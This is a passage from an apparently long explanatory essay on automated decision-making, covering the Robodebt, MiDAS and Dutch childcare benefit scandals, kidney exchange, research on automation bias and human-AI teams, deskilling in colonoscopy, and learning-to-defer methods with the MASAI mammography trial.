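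Most of the damage came from how the authority treated parents after a check. NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020) recounts that, from 2012, the authority treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a document incorrectly or paid too little of their own share. It also treated dual nationality as a ground for suspicion. Parents lost the allowance without learning why. A badly completed form could ruin a family, whereas under a milder policy an unnecessary check would have meant only an afternoon of paperwork.

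Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes the case of a mother named Gerda. The tax office ruled that she had committed fraud and ordered her and her husband to repay all their childcare support at €1,500 a month, which was more than she earned. Penalties raised the debt from €30,000 to €170,000, and the authorities took the couple's two daughters into care. Courts removed 3,104 children from families caught up in the scandal, though that number alone doesn't show how many would have stayed at home without it.

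Amnesty International estimates that tens of thousands of parents were falsely accused. An error rate like Michigan's would be hard to define here, because an official who demanded all the money back over a mistake on a form might have been following the policy exactly. Checking only whether officials had applied the policy correctly would have missed many of the worst decisions.

A parliamentary committee exposed the injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. Parliament then set up a second inquiry into how it had happened. The first conclusion of the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) is that wrong choices in designing, introducing, carrying out and amending laws laid the basis for much of the misery. Families whose children had been removed from home were slow to get a remedy. By early 2024, 722 families had asked for help, 30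 had obtained longer visits, and in 23 cases the children were back at home.

### What did autonomy add?

A crude way to compare the cases is by total harm, estimated as the number of decisions times the share that are wrong times the damage from each wrong decision.

In Australia, automation mainly increased the number of decisions. The department had enough staff for 20,000 investigations a year, so without automation the reviews it planned for one year would have taken 39 years. High labour costs had limited the damage a bad rule could do, although nobody had intended them as a safeguard. Automation probably also raised the share of decisions that were wrong, because the department stopped asking employers for the information that would have corrected the errors.

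In Michigan, the share of wrong decisions was extremely high, and letting the software decide alone seems to have raised it. In the Netherlands, the biggest factor was the damage each decision did, which came from policy. A different scoring model might have spread the checks more fairly among families, but the families it selected would have faced the same penalties.

The official inquiries emphasised different causes. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Australian royal commission as finding that removing the human element was "a key factor in the harm" that Robodebt did. The Dutch inquiry began with lawmaking. Both can be right about their own case. It also makes little sense to assign the software a percentage of the blame, because the factors multiply each other's effects. If Robodebt's calculation had been lawful, most of its letters would have been only a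 nuisance, and if the department had kept its old staffing, the unlawful calculation would have wronged far fewer people.

Savings targets made the errors harder for the people running the scheme to notice. When someone paid a debt they did not owe, the money counted as recovered, so wrongly charging more people made the scheme look more successful. This is the problem of a bad proxy again, but here ministers and senior officials were pursuing the proxy. A human reviewer whose managers wanted those savings would have been under the same pressure.

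### Software that learned nothing

The software in these scandals was mostly much simpler than AI, although people often cite them as warnings about it. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that the royal commission called Robodebt's automation "a system of business rules", which stayed the same until somebody changed them. Robodebt's central calculation was a simple division. As the claimants described it, MiDAS also used fixed rules to turn mismatched records into accusations. Only the Dutch risk model learned from data, and it selected people for checks but did not determine what they owed.

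The cases are therefore poor evidence of how often a modern AI system makes mistakes, but better evidence of how institutions behave once a computer can carry out their decisions cheaply. A more intelligent program would not have fixed Robodebt, because the department no longer collected the fortnightly pay records needed for a correct answer. With only an annual total, even the best model could only have produced a guess at how much the student in the example had earned in March.

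The flaw in averaging persisted for years, although the rules were simple enough that it should have been easy to find, and a tribunal could explain it in a few sentences. Mr S could show what was wrong by describing his shifts, whereas a parent given a high score by a learned model may not know what to dispute. The royal commission worried that more sophisticated AI would do greater harm, because it can act at the same speed and scale but makes it harder to find where a failure began.

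On the other hand, AI could weaken the usual excuse for removing the human check. The old investigations were expensive because staff had to obtain and read pay records. A current language model could probably read a folder of payslips and summarise it for an officer at very little cost. Whether an agency used it to check more debts properly or to issue more of them would depend on its goals.

Robodebt did not use software that learns, so a law limited to such software would not have applied to it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) avoided this gap by covering automated decision-making in general. For example, it recommended that agencies make both their business rules and their algorithms available to independent experts.

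### Kidney exchange

Kidney exchange programmes also rely on software for decisions with serious consequences, but people have kept more control over it. A patient with kidney failure may have a willing donor, such as her husband, whose blood group or tissue type is incompatible with hers. If another couple has the same problem, each donor may be able to give a kidney to the other's partner. Swaps can also involve three or more couples in a circle. A pool of several hundred couples has far too many possible combinations to compare by hand, so an algorithm searches for the best set of swaps and proposes it to the hospitals.

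People debate what "best" means before the algorithm runs. The obvious objective is to propose as many transplants as possible, but this can lead to fewer being carried out, because a late test may rule out any of them and one failure usually cancels the whole exchange. Suppose that one couple could join either a swap between two couples or a circle of three. The obvious objective favours the circle. If each transplant has an independent probability *p* of passing, the swap produces 2*p*² transplants on average and the circle 3*p*³. These are equal when *p* is two thirds. At 80% the circle is better, 1.54 to 1.28, and at 60% the swap is better, 0.72 to 0.65.

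Some proposed transplants never take place, so the number proposed is a proxy for the number carried out. A programme can improve this proxy by studying how often proposals fail. Other choices depend on values. Some patients have antibodies that make almost every donor unsuitable. Giving them priority may reduce the total number of transplants, but without it they may die waiting. Because the algorithm's weights are explicit, doctors, ethicists and patients can debate how much priority is fair. In Australia there was no comparable debate about averaging, and even the proposal that went to Cabinet left it out.

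A match is also only a proposal. The hospitals test whether the patient's blood reacts against the donor's cells, and they examine the donor again. The surgeon may know that the patient has an infection that is not yet in the database. Either transplant team, the patient or the donor can refuse, and they have days or weeks to decide, using information of their own. If they refuse, the other couples in the exchange may lose their transplants too, but no transplant goes ahead until people agree, whereas Robodebt imposed a debt by default.

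| System | Who set the objective | Who could contest a result | How soon errors became visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Ministers and senior officials, with a savings target | The recipient, who had to find old pay records | Within months to recipients, though the scheme ran until November 2019 |
| MiDAS | The state agency | The claimant, often with a poor explanation of the charge | About two years until the agency promised to double-check |
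| Dutch childcare benefit | Lawmakers and the tax authority | The parent, who had received no reasons | About eight years from the 2012 policy to the first parliamentary report |
| Kidney exchange | Transplant programmes, after open debate | Patient, donor and both hospitals, before surgery | Usually in tests before surgery |

Some errors in kidney exchange can still go unnoticed. An unsuitable match will probably fail a test within weeks, but if the weights unfairly disadvantage a patient, that patient just keeps waiting. As with the care-management software, somebody has to compare groups of patients, here by waiting time, to notice the unfairness.

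The hospitals' power to refuse is also only one of several differences between kidney exchanges and the benefits systems. People join a kidney exchange voluntarily, and everyone involved wants the transplant to succeed, whereas the benefits agencies were demanding money from people who could not opt out. Giving an official the power to reject each debt under Robodebt would not have changed that.

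One of Glenn's cases shows that a human review can fail to correct the software's error. Ms H was told she owed $5,874.53 because the software had averaged her pay from one employer over a whole year, although she had left the job in November. She asked for a reassessment and uploaded her bank statements and employment contract. A compliance officer reviewed her case and wrongly decided that she had worked there all year. Nine days later she received a letter from a debt collector. The department reduced the debt to zero only after that.

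## Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

Researchers have used experiments to study how often human reviewers miss the software's mistakes, which one case like Ms H's cannot show. These experiments typically compare people working alone, software working alone, and people working with the software's advice.

### Better than people alone, worse than the better of the two

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most tested older kinds of AI, not language models. The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy or quality, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

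People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would do better than about 74% of people without it. But people with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, so on the measures the researchers chose, it would usually have been better to use only one of them.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Combining the two improved on people's performance by 0.46 when people were better, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. The result also depended on the task. When people chose between fixed options, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.27. When they created something, such as a text or an image, it did better by 0.19, though there were too few results to be sure that this gain was real.

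Vaccaro and her colleagues illustrate the pattern with an experiment by Cabrera and others, in which the design and the AI's accuracy were the same across different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% correct | 73% | 90% |

They hypothesise that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. Those who could barely tell a fake review from a real one had little basis for rejecting the AI's answer.

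How good the person's judgement has to be depends on how accurate the machine is. Suppose the machine gets a share *A* of cases right, and the person wrongly rejects a share *r* of its right answers and corrects a share *c* of its wrong ones. Together they get *A* − *Ar* + (1 − *A*)*c* of the cases right. This is better than the machine alone only if *c* ÷ *r* is greater than *A* ÷ (1 − *A*).

For the hotel reviews, the machine's accuracy, *A*, is 73%, so to improve on the machine alone, people had to be more than 2.7 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to reject a right one. They would reach the 69% in the table if, for example, they rejected 12 of every 73 right answers and corrected 8 of every 27 wrong ones, a ratio of only 1.8. If the machine is right 95% of the time, the ratio has to exceed 19, and at 99% it has to exceed 99. People reviewing more accurate software therefore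 have to be more discerning to improve on it, but they see fewer mistakes to learn from.

This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. On the sepsis ward, one missed infection may do more harm than twenty unnecessary blood tests. A doctor who orders extra tests against the software's advice could make the ward's decisions less accurate overall and still save lives.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the comparison for generative AI, using 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier set. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone, so the second figure comes from a small part of the evidence. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

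The 2026 analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to publish, so many of them probably used models well behind the current ones. Still, the analysis makes it less likely that the earlier shortfall was limited to older AI. The two analyses differ on explanations, which made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis but were associated with larger gains over people alone in the 2026 one.

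### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. A person makes an error of commission by acting on wrong advice, as when sepsis software recommends antibiotics for a patient who doesn't need them and the doctor gives them. The doctor makes an error of omission if she overlooks a sick patient because no alert appeared. Omissions are probably harder for a hospital to notice, since the record contains no recommendation to question.

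People also reject good advice, especially after seeing software make a mistake, a tendency called algorithm aversion. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews studies of this and of automation bias, the tendency to rely on software too much. Time pressure and complex tasks can increase automation bias, while holding people accountable for their decisions reduces it. People rely on software less after repeatedly seeing it make the same mistake, but they are more willing to use an algorithm if they have some control over it.

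Both tendencies occur outside the laboratory. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites a study of live facial recognition in London, where police judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States have done the opposite with software that estimates a defendant's risk, frequently overriding its recommendations to release people before trial and keeping them in jail. They have also often been harsher on Black defendants than on White defendants with the same score.

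Green and Yiling Chen found similar problems in their 2019 risk-assessment experiments. An algorithm's advice could make people's predictions more accurate, but people usually misjudged when to depart from it and showed racial bias in how they used it. A person can therefore add a new bias to a decision as well as remove the software's bias.

According to Green, automation bias persists even after people receive training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output.

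### Physicians with GPT-4

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues tested whether a chatbot helps physicians with difficult diagnoses. In November and December 2023, they randomly assigned 50 American physicians to work with or without GPT-4, then one of the leading language models. Both groups could use their ordinary reference sources. Each physician had an hour for up to six cases based on real patients. The cases had never been published, so they could not have been in the model's training data.

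The physicians named their three most likely diagnoses, listed the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed the next steps. Graders who did not know each physician's group scored all of this, so a good argument earned points even if the final diagnosis was wrong.

The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated benefit was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, points out that this interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. The physicians' answers hardly improved with GPT-4, even though it had a median score of 92% when working alone.

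The trial did not measure why the physicians gained so little, so it does not show that algorithm aversion was the cause. They may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or they may have asked poor questions. The researchers had refined their own instructions to GPT-4 through repeated attempts, whereas five of the 25 physicians in the GPT-4 group had never used a language model. Better training might help physicians ask better questions, but it would do less for those who had already made up their minds.

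GPT-4's own result of 92% is also less impressive than it looks. It comes from three runs on six cases, and the model's estimated lead over physicians working without it was between 2 and 30 points. Clinicians had already examined the patients and summarised what mattered, whereas on a ward somebody has to notice that the patient looks grey before a model can take it into account. Goh and colleagues therefore warn against using their result to argue for diagnosis without a physician.

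The trial used a model from 2023, and physicians now have better models and more practice with them. But by the arithmetic above, physicians have less room to improve on a better model, at least when both work from the same written summary.

### Screeners who overrode wrong scores

The strongest evidence that people can catch a machine's mistakes comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Screeners at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016, they began seeing a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would later be placed outside the home or be the subject of another report. If the score for placement risk was 18 or higher, they needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

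The fault sometimes made database queries wrongly return zero for parts of a family's history, so the screen showed the wrong score. Most errors were small, but some were large. Creating such errors on purpose would have been unethical, but De-Arteaga and colleagues could study them afterwards by calculating what the scores should have been. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the software's introduction.

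The researchers first checked that the screeners were using the score at all, since people who ignore software will also ignore its mistakes. The share of reports investigated stayed at about 45%, but the choice of reports changed. Among families whose correct score called for an investigation, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

The screeners were fairly good at noticing when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. The visits that followed suggest they chose well. Social workers offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, but to 15% of the others in that range.

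Scores that were too high were harder to reject. When the software wrongly marked an investigation as mandatory, screeners still investigated 57% of these cases, compared with 66% of all cases with that label. Some of those families may have needed a visit anyway, because a caller can report something alarming about a family with a low score. But having to get a supervisor's approval may also have discouraged screeners from rejecting the label.

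De-Arteaga and her colleagues suggest several reasons for the screeners' success. The screeners heard what the caller said, which the score did not include. They could also look up the family's records, which still contained the correct history. And they had learned the job before the software arrived, so they knew how to interpret those records without a score.

This may also help explain why the screeners did better than the physicians in the GPT-4 trial. The physicians had roughly the same information as the model, so they had to reason better than it did to catch its mistakes, while the screeners only had to notice when the number on the screen did not fit the caller's account or the family's records. The two studies differ in too many other ways to prove this, but it is consistent with the kidney exchange, where hospitals check a proposed match with their own tests.

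Even in Allegheny, people corrected individual decisions but apparently did not discover the underlying fault. A screener who investigates a family despite its low score has no particular reason to suspect the database. To find the cause, somebody has to collect the cases where screeners disagreed with the software and look for what they have in common.

### Do people lose the skill to check?

New screeners in Allegheny will learn the job with a score on the screen, so they may never develop the judgement their predecessors used to correct the score. Experienced staff could lose that judgement through lack of practice.

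Colonoscopy is a good place to look for such a loss of skill. The doctor moves a camera through the bowel to find growths, and software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The software often helps while it is on. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that may become cancerous, in 44.7% of examinations with the software and 36.7% without it. To find out whether doctors lose skill, researchers have to see how they perform when the software is off again.

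Zhou summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that introduced Olympus software in late 2021. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after, all performed without its help. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

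A six-point fall in three months would be alarming if the software caused it, but the study was observational, and the patients examined before and after differed in sex and in how often they had sedation. The researchers adjusted for such differences, though Zhou thinks others probably remain. The study also did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre (2025), points to workload. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors might have missed more adenomas even if the centres had never bought the software.

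*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,013 colonoscopies performed by 13 Norwegian doctors between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked without software, then with a system called GI Genius, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp, or growth, of at least 5 millimetres.

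| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software. Their later figure of 36.3% mostly reflects differences between the patients rather than a lasting improvement, and the adjusted analysis found no significant change from their initial rate. Experienced doctors gained nothing from the software and showed no significant loss after its removal.

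The Norwegian result weakens the case for a rapid loss of skill but does not rule one out. Experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp after the software was removed were 0.93 times what they had been before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate for adenomas, 0.69, is below that range, but its own interval, from 0.53 to 0.89, overlaps with the Norwegian one, so a moderate loss is compatible with both studies. Three of the inexperienced Norwegian doctors performed 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase, too few to say much about any of them.

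The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it. Doctors who rely on a more helpful system for ten years could fare differently. Neither study followed doctors for that long or included any who had trained with AI from the start.

### Making people think first

Designers can try to prevent automation bias by changing when and how people see the advice. One method, cognitive forcing, interrupts quick, habitual decisions so that people have to think. Doctors already use versions of it, such as checklists and a pause before settling on a diagnosis.

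In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions with 199 people recruited online. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. The researchers simulated the AI so they could control its mistakes. It misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, and in one version they also saw a warning when the AI was uncertain. In the cognitive forcing versions, participants had to click a button to see the suggestion, make their own decision first, or wait 30 seconds while, according to an on-screen message, the AI processed the picture.

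When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestion and explanation immediately picked the right ingredient only 8% of the time. Cognitive forcing raised this to 27% and reduced how often people followed the wrong suggestion from 64% to 48%. People who had no AI picked the right ingredient in 49% of the same meals, so cognitive forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to bad advice.

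Cognitive forcing made almost no difference to accuracy over all meals, including those where the AI was right. Participants who had the AI picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with cognitive forcing and 56% without it, compared with 42% for those who had no AI. Those given cognitive forcing caught more of the AI's mistakes, so they may also have rejected slightly more of its correct suggestions, although the experiment did not establish this. If they did, whether cognitive forcing is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to follow bad advice than to ignore good advice.

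People also found these systems more complex, and the designs that best protected them from wrong suggestions tended to be the ones they trusted and liked less. These systems also take more time to use. If the doctor on the night shift had to wait 30 seconds for each of her forty alerts, she would wait 20 minutes in total, and she might think about something else during that time.

The benefits of cognitive forcing were also uneven, so a hospital could not assume that its least careful staff would gain the most. On the complete task of choosing both ingredients, it significantly improved resistance to wrong suggestions among people who enjoy mental effort, but not among those who enjoy it less. Both groups became better at picking the ingredient to remove.

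Later research does not support cognitive forcing as a general solution. *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions findings that it can worsen automation bias. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cautions that too much interruption can increase mental effort and reduce performance. A ward might do better to use cognitive forcing only for the few decisions that are hardest to reverse.

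Feedback may be a better way to teach people when to trust a system. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of all 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis, found that most experiments gave people little chance to learn from results. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better when participants were told whether their decisions were right. Explanations were associated with good results when people also received this feedback and with poor results when they did not.

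This comparison is between different experiments, so something other than feedback could explain the difference. Feedback is still a plausible explanation, because people can hardly learn when to distrust a system if they never find out when it was wrong. On the sepsis ward, doctors could receive a weekly list of patients for whom they had overruled the software, showing which of them turned out to have sepsis. The list would also need to include patients for whom they had accepted its recommendation, or doctors would learn only about the cases where they had disagreed with it.

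### Can a human check make a bad system acceptable?

Green considers what happens when governments rely on a human check without knowing whether it works. He examined 41 laws, proposals, official guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, some stress officials' freedom to overrule the software, and the most demanding call for "meaningful" oversight. He found little evidence that people could do what any of these policies relied on them to do.

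He concludes that such policies can do harm, because they make flawed software seem safe enough to use. An agency can advertise the software as more accurate than its staff and, when someone questions its accuracy, reply that the staff check every result. If a decision turns out badly, the person who approved it takes the blame, while the managers who chose the software, set the workload and decided what the reviewer would see may escape scrutiny.

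One of his examples is the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit after an incorrect facial-recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the police officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time, and he and the other police leaders were responsible for using it.

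Green finds a deeper confusion in *State v. Loomis*, the 2016 case in which Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court relied on judges' discretion to guard against errors and bias in the score. It also upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. Green objects that there is no reason to use a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that if it is allowed to, judges need better protection against its errors than a reminder to use their discretion.

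Green doubts that cognitive forcing, training and written reasons for overruling the software will improve poor oversight enough, though he accepts that the question is open and that some improvement is likely. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. He argues that judging the quality of a prediction is harder than making one.

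This is a good objection when reviewers have only the data the software uses. It is weaker for the Allegheny screeners, who could hear the caller and consult the original records. Green knew of the Allegheny study and treated it as an exception to otherwise discouraging research. Asking what made it an exception seems more useful, because an agency can give its reviewers separate information, enough time and permission to disagree.

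Better oversight would answer only part of Green's criticism. If a system violates people's rights even when its predictions are correct, a skilled reviewer may only make the system easier for the agency to defend. Green therefore wants agencies to explain in writing why they should use an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that their proposed human check works. The public would review these reasons, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

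A hospital could gather some of that evidence before connecting the sepsis software to real patients. Suppose it gave a doctor 200 practice charts, 20 of them with a deliberately wrong recommendation. If she corrected 12 of the 20 but rejected 9 of the 180 good recommendations, her review would leave three fewer errors than the software alone. If she corrected only 4 at the end of a night shift and still rejected 9 good ones, her review would leave five more errors than the software alone. The hospital would then have a reason to change the shift, the screen or the number of alerts.

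A test that uses planted mistakes would probably overestimate how often doctors catch the machine's mistakes in normal work. Doctors who know they are taking part may be more alert than usual, and planted mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones. A hospital would also need to repeat the test after every major software update, since a doctor who has learned to recognise the old version's mistakes may miss the new one's.

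## Which decisions should be left to the machine?

Once a hospital has measured how often its doctors and its software make mistakes, it can consider which cases a doctor needs to see. Reviewing every case leaves doctors less time for the patients who need them most, but with no review, the software will make mistakes that doctors would have caught. For most systems, the sensible policy is to review only some cases, and the organisation has to decide case by case.

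### A rule that compares costs

As a basic rule, the machine should decide a case if its expected cost of error (the chance of an error multiplied by the cost of that error) is lower than a person's expected cost of error plus the cost of the person's review. If an error costs 100 and a review costs 4, in any unit the organisation chooses, the machine should decide when its error rate is less than four percentage points above the person's.

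| Case | Machine decides | Person decides | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3% × 100 = 3 | 2% × 100 + 4 = 6 | Machine |
| Hard | 20% × 100 = 20 | 10% × 100 + 4 = 14 | Person |

Under the rule, the machine decides the easy case even though the person is slightly more accurate. Over 100 such cases, the machine makes one more mistake than the person would, which costs 100, but using the machine saves 400 in review.

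If *m* and *h* are the error rates of the machine and the human, *C* is the cost of an error and *r* the cost of a review, the machine should decide when *mC* < *hC* + *r*, or *m* − *h* < *r* ÷ *C*. Here *r* ÷ *C* is 0.04, so the machine should decide if its error rate is less than 4 percentage points above the person's. Because the rule depends on the difference between the two rates, a machine that errs 20% of the time should still decide a case that people would get wrong 17% of the time. If errors cost 1,000 instead of 100, the easy case should go to a person as well, because the expected cost would be 30 with the machine and 24 with a person, including the review.

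Applying the rule to each case can work better than choosing one policy for all of them. Suppose a ward has 80 easy cases and 20 hard ones. Giving the easy cases to the machine and the hard ones to people has a total expected cost of 520, compared with 640 if the machine decides everything and 760 if people do. A manager who compared only the last two totals would automate every decision.

Sometimes the balance between automation and human control should be set for each subtask rather than for each case. San Martín and Trekker (2026), in *Introducing Human-Centeredness in AI-Assisted Lexicography*, argue for this approach in dictionary writing. To produce a definition, a lexicographer might write the instructions and supply a collection of texts, let a language model draft the entry, and then check and revise it. The right balance also depends on the language, since models tend to do better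 in languages with plenty of written material. A publisher could reasonably automate more of its English dictionary than of its dictionary for a language with little written material.

### Software that can abstain

To use the rule, the software needs an error rate for each individual case rather than an average over all cases. In selective prediction, the software estimates how likely it is to be right about each case and answers only if that estimate is high enough. C. K. Chow studied the trade-off between mistakes and abstentions in 1957 and 1970. In the simplest version, a mistake carries a penalty of 1, an abstention carries a fixed penalty of *c*, and the software should answer only when its estimated probability of being right is at least 1 − *c*.

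With the costs above, *c* is 4 ÷ 100, so the software needs to be 96% confident. A program that examines photographs of moles would then classify a mole as harmless if it put the chance of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, below 4%, and as melanoma if it put the chance above 96%. It would leave anything in between to a doctor. A clinic with a fixed number of doctors could instead limit how often the software may abstain, for example by sending the doctors only the 50 photographs with the least certain classifications each day.

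Chow's threshold does not account for what happens after the software abstains. Fixing the cost of abstaining at 4 means assuming that the doctor never makes a mistake. Suppose the software is 90% confident about a mole, so the expected cost of letting it decide is 10. If the doctor were perfect, abstaining would cost only 4, so the software should abstain. But if doctors get 10% of such moles wrong, the expected cost of abstaining is 14, and the software should decide.

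Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, argued that software should learn about the person's errors as well as its own. For example, melanomas without pigment may be very difficult for a program to recognise, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, passing them on makes the result worse. For an illness the doctor knows well, the software should pass on even slightly uncertain cases. They named this approach learning to defer, and proved that ordinary selective prediction is a special form of it in which the person's expected loss is the same in every case.

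### How a machine learns to defer

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, describe how to train a system that can leave decisions to a human expert. Each training example contains information about the case, the correct answer, and the answer an expert gave. The system learns a classifier, which predicts the answer, and a rejector, which chooses whether the classifier or the expert should decide.

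Both can be part of the same neural network. If a case has ten possible answers, Mozannar and Sontag give the network an eleventh output, "defer", and the network divides a total of 1 among all eleven. Let *p*(correct) be the share it gives the correct answer and *p*(defer) the share it gives to deferring. Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

- If the expert was wrong about the example, the loss is −log *p*(correct).
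- If the expert was right, the loss is −log *p*(correct) − log *p*(defer).

The network can therefore reduce its loss by deferring only on examples like those the expert got right. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the best possible solution defers exactly when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's best answer. Their framework can also add a penalty for consulting the expert, equivalent to the review cost of 4.

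The proof assumes that the network can represent any pattern, but a real network has limited capacity and data, so it helps to train the classifier and the rejector together. The classifier can then neglect what the expert already does well. In one test, a simulated expert recognised five of ten kinds of object perfectly and guessed at the rest. With 2,000 training images, joint training got 70.1% of the test images right, while a method that trained the two parts separately and compared their confidence got 62.3%.

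In another test, the expert's answers came from people paid to label small pictures, who were right about 95.2% of the time on average. The combined system was right 96.3% of the time, about one point better than the people alone. The software decided 52% of the pictures itself, getting 99.2% of those right, and left the rest to the people.

The method even worked in an experiment by Madras and colleagues where the person was less accurate overall than the software. They simulated a judge who predicted whether defendants would reoffend and was unreliable about younger ones. The software learned to defer less often on younger defendants, and the best combinations outperformed both the judge and the software alone. But the researchers told the judge, and not the software, whether each defendant had gone on to reoffend violently, which is part of the answer and which no real judge could know.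 The experiment shows that the software can exploit a judge's strengths, but it does not measure how large those strengths are in an actual court.

Real organisations may also lack a record of what people decided without the software's advice in cases where the right answer later became known. A clinic rarely learns whether a mole was cancerous if the doctor chose not to remove it. Mozannar and Sontag's partial solution is to collect expert answers for a sample of cases and train a second model to predict where the expert would have erred in the rest.

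### One radiologist or two?

The best evidence on dividing cases between people and AI in practice comes from breast-cancer screening. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists interpreting hundreds of images a week, most without any sign of cancer, while programmes struggle to find enough staff. The second reading of an obviously normal image is a natural place to save time.

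*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the Swedish MASAI trial, which tested this on 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. Half of the women had standard screening with two readers. For the other half, software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. Two readers also assessed any examination the software failed to score.

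The software also marked suspicious spots in images with a score of 8 or more. Radiologists first read the image without these marks and then switched them on. Every image still had at least one human reader, and only radiologists could recall a woman for more tests.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. These include interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result, either before the next screening or within two years.

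| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists with AI support did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* also reported "fewer missed cancer cases", with a 12% fall in interval cancers. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the fall could be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that the new procedure was not more than 20% worse, and it narrowly succeeded.

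The extra cancers in the AI group are also not fully explained. Random assignment should have put about as many women with cancer in each group, yet screening and follow-up found 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other. Screening found 76 more with AI, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the remaining 65 are probably slow-growing cancers that standard screening would have found in the next round. Others may be due to chance, and some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive type of early cancer, which makes it less likely that harmless tumours explain most of the difference. Later rounds of screening should make the cause clearer.

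MASAI changed the number of readers for women in the AI group and also showed their radiologists risk scores and marks, so the trial cannot separate the effects of these changes. The marks may well have led radiologists to the extra cancers, while the change in the number of readers saved the time. MASAI also did not test learning to defer, because Transpara sorted women by their risk of cancer without estimating where radiologists tend to err.

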